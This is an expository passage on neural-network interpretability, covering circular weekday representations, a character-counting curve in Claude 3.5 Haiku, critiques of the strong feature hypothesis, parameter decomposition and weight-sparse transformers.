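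Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, which is about chance, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

In the two larger models, the team moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of that layer's activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, so the circle alone could encode the day. The team also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mostly on the point's angle. This is good evidence for a two-dimensional unit, because no single direction determines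 an angle.

### Removing one direction from a circle

Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees and the other days follow at equal distances. Removing the vertical direction leaves only the cosine of each angle:

| Day | Reading that remains |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

Removing any single direction in the plane destroys the same amount of the signal on average, but the days the network confuses depend on the direction removed. A researcher who tested only Thursday and Friday might wrongly conclude that the removed direction specifically separates those two days. The damage shows that the network depends on something in the plane, but it doesn't justify naming the direction after the days the network confused.

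Equal damage at every angle doesn't show that two dimensions form a single unit either, since two independent variables, such as colour and shape, can also produce it. The activations can distinguish the two cases, because the sine and cosine of a weekday represented on a circle are not independent. If the cosine is 1, the day must be Monday, so the sine must be 0.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, so it can also mislead. For example, a neuron that detects weekends needs only the direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday on the circle of days. Both days have a projection of 0.90 onto that direction, and no other day's projection exceeds 0.22. The circle is still irreducible by their definition, even though the relevant variable for this neuron is a single direction.

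### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model isn't given the lengths of its tokens, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width and work out whether the next word fits.

The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. A linear probe on an early layer can still explain 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction.

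Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the main dimensions of this space and compared the damage with that from zeroing random subspaces of the same size. The damage was large only where the next token was a line break, which is stronger evidence than the comparison with random subspaces alone. In a finer test, they took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they edited only the six dimensions.

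Storing two numbers on a curve lets a model compare them in a way that a single direction doesn't. An attention head compares two activations by applying its weights, multiplying the results entry by entry, and adding the products. If the model stored the character count and the line width as lengths along one direction, the sum would be proportional to count times width. A line with 45 of 50 characters would score 2,250 and a line with 45 of 100 would score 4,500, although only the first is nearly full.

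Now suppose both numbers lie on a circle, with two degrees per character. The comparison gives cos 10° = 0.98 for the first line and cos 110° = −0.34 for the second. Rotating one circle by ten degrees moves the highest score to lines with exactly five characters left. Haiku's heads do something similar with their more complicated curves. Several heads with different offsets can together distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head can't do alone.

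A dictionary of latents describes the same curve in ten pieces, each covering a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Removing one latent's direction would probably do the most harm in lines whose length is near the range it covers. The latent would therefore look like a unit, even though the heads rotate the whole curve at once.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of one representation, but say that the latents carry a *complexity tax*. Ten latents for the count and ten for the width could require 100 pairwise interactions, while the curves require one rotation. Still, the team learned what to look for from the latents after its first attempts, including probes for single directions, had failed.

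### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more general case against relying on directions in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He accepts the weak linear representation hypothesis but doubts the strong version, in which networks represent essentially all features as directions. He also doubts that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. If both assumptions were true, a long enough list of labelled directions would completely describe a network.

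One of his examples is a loop counter. A program that repeats a step ten times has to track how many repetitions it has done, but this number needn't correspond to anything in its input or output. Researchers who judge a direction by the texts that activate it would probably fail to understand such a counter.

This is a strong objection to requiring an obvious meaning, but a weak objection to treating primitives as directions, since a counter could still lie along a direction. Researchers could also identify the counter by its effects. If changing its value from 3 to 7 made the network do four fewer repetitions, that would be good evidence that it was a counter. Haiku's character count shows that researchers can find quantities that are not explicit in the tokens, but that count is still a fact about the text, which makes it easier to find than a count of the network's own steps.

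Smith also argues, borrowing from Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may vary with context. In small language models, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. Many of these latents seemed to have a more specific role on the texts that activated them most.

A network's weights are the same for every input, so the same components always read a given direction. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes weights as a network's most natural global components for this reason, though superposition makes them hard to read directly. A direction's effect can still depend on which other features are active. For example, a neuron that detects blue squares by computing ReLU(blue + square − 1) responds to "blue" only when "square" is also active. A direction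 can therefore have one stable role that takes several conditions to describe, and a label such as "plural noun" may omit most of them.

A list of active features may also omit how they fit together. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that most programs use data structures far more complex than sets. The phrases "a red cube and a blue egg" and "a blue cube and a red egg" involve the same two colours and two shapes. A network that distinguishes them must connect each colour with its shape, and deleting a "red" direction wouldn't show how it does so.

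### Rules that a network follows without storing

Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents a rule *explicitly* if some part of it stands for the rule, as a line in a rulebook does. It represents the rule *tacitly* if it is simply built so that it behaves accordingly. A chess-playing network might never move a knight illegally even though none of its activations stands for the rule about knights.

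Some rules have to be tacit. If a network looked up the knight's rule, something would still have to apply it, and if applying a rule always required another stored rule, the process would never end. Smith later wrote in a review of his essay that he should have been more confident, and that this regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that require each feature to have its own meaning.

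The regress shows that a system can't rely only on explicit representations, but it can still use some. Smith, for example, expects a chess player to have an explicit representation of the board. A tacit rule can also be a computational primitive, because primitives include operations as well as variables. The blue-square neuron's weights and bias implement the rule "blue and square", although no activation represents that rule.

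Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, read rules of this kind from the weights of small networks trained on logical formulas. In their introductory example, neurons 4 and 10 each receive x₃ and x₆ and compute whether both are true. The same neurons can take part in other rules, so the unit is a group of neurons with a shared operation. Most of their evidence comes from networks with a single hidden layer.

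Tacit computation matters most when we interpret an ablation. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. Some variable presumably records the chosen move, but there may be no variable for why that move was better. Deleting the variable that records the move would ruin the program's play, but we would learn nothing about the search.

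### Decomposing the weights

If rules are in the weights, researchers might find units by splitting the weights. *Parameter decomposition* writes a network's weights as a sum of simpler parts, with the aim that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Lee Sharkey, one of the method's developers, compares it to unmerging a model. If someone had combined many specialist networks into one, the goal would be to recover the specialists.

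*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three objectives shared by the first two versions of parameter decomposition, both from 2025. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each part should be as simple as possible. In the earlier, attribution-based version, every part is a full set of the network's weights, so a thousand parts take a thousand times the memory of the original weights. This version estimates each part's influence on the output and favours solutions in which few parts have much influence.

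The stochastic version uses smaller parts, each of which belongs to a single weight matrix, reads one direction and writes one direction. Suppose a layer turns (x, y) into (y, 2x). One part reads x and writes 2x to the second entry, while the other reads y and writes it to the first. On the input (3, 0), the output is (0, 6) and the part that reads y contributes nothing. Removing that part doesn't change the output here, but it would for any input where y is not zero.

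A small extra network assigns each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. The method then multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with g = 1 stays intact and a part with g = 0 can be scaled down by any amount. Training keeps the total importance low while keeping the output close to the original.

Testing many combinations catches errors that a single joint removal would miss. If two parts cancel, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to treat both as important. Redundancy is harder to handle, because if either of two parts can do the same job alone, the method has to keep one, but its objectives don't determine which.

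In toy models, where researchers know the mechanisms in advance, these methods have found the right ones in several difficult cases. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) lists mechanisms that don't line up with neurons, heads or layers, mechanisms that act on features in superposition, and multidimensional mechanisms. Other work recovered the heads that continue a repeated sequence in a toy transformer. But if each part reads one direction, a mechanism that reads a whole circle takes several parts, which researchers then have to group.

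Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their version adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts to remove. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were ever in use and 205 at a typical token. The table gives the model's prediction loss with different parts switched on.

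| Parts switched on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts | 2.72 |
| Important parts, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 raises perplexity from about 15 to 19. By the team's comparison, the reduced model is as good as the original was after about 12% of its training. Many of the parts respond to coherent kinds of input. The team also used the decomposition to edit how the model predicts emotions. In attention layers, the parts usually spanned several heads, so there is reason to doubt that single heads are the natural units there.

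The decomposition doesn't fully meet its own standard. Ideally, removing any combination of the unimportant parts would leave the model's predictions unchanged. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25.3. This result makes it hard to treat the parts as the network's definitive mechanisms, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable.

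In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models. According to a comment in the discussion of the paper, the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every token.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model over a hundred times larger. The method decomposes the activations and weights together and ties each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes, partly because the same weights could otherwise be decomposed in many different ways. Decomposing the weights therefore doesn't remove the problem of choosing units, and in this method the choice again depends on activation features.

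### Training a network to have small circuits

Researchers can train a network that is easier to decompose, instead of starting with a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

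Sparse training gives the coordinate axes a special status because the number of non-zero weights depends on the choice of axes. A neuron that reads only the first of two entries has weights (1, 0), so only one weight is non-zero. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same neuron has weights of about (0.71, 0.71), and both are non-zero. Sparse training therefore favours axes for which each component reads from and writes to as few entries as possible.

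The team tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with everything outside the circuit held at its average value. They required a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss.

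Gao and colleagues report that the circuits are both sufficient and necessary. Sufficiency is partly built into the search, which selects circuits that reach the target loss. It also depends on the constant average values that the other components still supply. The necessity test is more independent. When the team ablated only a circuit's few components and left the rest of the network intact, performance fell severely. Passing both tests is much better evidence than necessity alone, because components that merely keep the network running would be unlikely to form a circuit that can do the task.

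The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. For example, two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat. The team confirmed that the full model makes this error, as do ordinary models of similar ability.

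The bracket circuit also combines explicit and tacit representation. The nesting depth has its own channel in the residual stream, while the rule for computing it exists only in the weights. Ablating the channel would have shown that depth matters, but the prediction about long lists required knowing the rule.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models are individually interpretable, far more than in ordinary models. The main difficulty is that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. More complex tasks also produced messier circuits, in which several components shared a concept.

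It is less clear whether ordinary models contain similar circuits. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. A test on a different task had a weaker effect. These results, which the team describes as preliminary, suggest that the two models share some variables.

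### What the damage might mean

If a direction lies in a circle or curve, removing it probably damages part of a larger unit. Researchers can test this by moving the activation around the whole shape. If the answers change in order, as they did for the weekdays, the shape is a better candidate for a primitive than any one direction in it.

A direction in the activations can also reflect mechanisms in the weights. Suppose one component of a weight matrix reads the direction x to choose a verb ending, and another reads x to choose a pronoun. Deleting x from the activations disables both mechanisms, while deleting one component from the weights affects only the verb or the pronoun. Given this result, x may still be a variable that both mechanisms use, but it is not either mechanism. If x only records a finished answer, as the chosen move does in the chess example, the computation that produced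 the answer happens earlier in the network.

Some single directions may still be units. In the string-closing circuit, the signal for the type of quotation mark lies along a single channel. One neuron writes it, one attention head reads it, and its two signs lead to different closing marks. Splitting the signal further wouldn't improve the explanation for that task. Those connections are much stronger evidence that the signal is a primitive than the damage from removing it.
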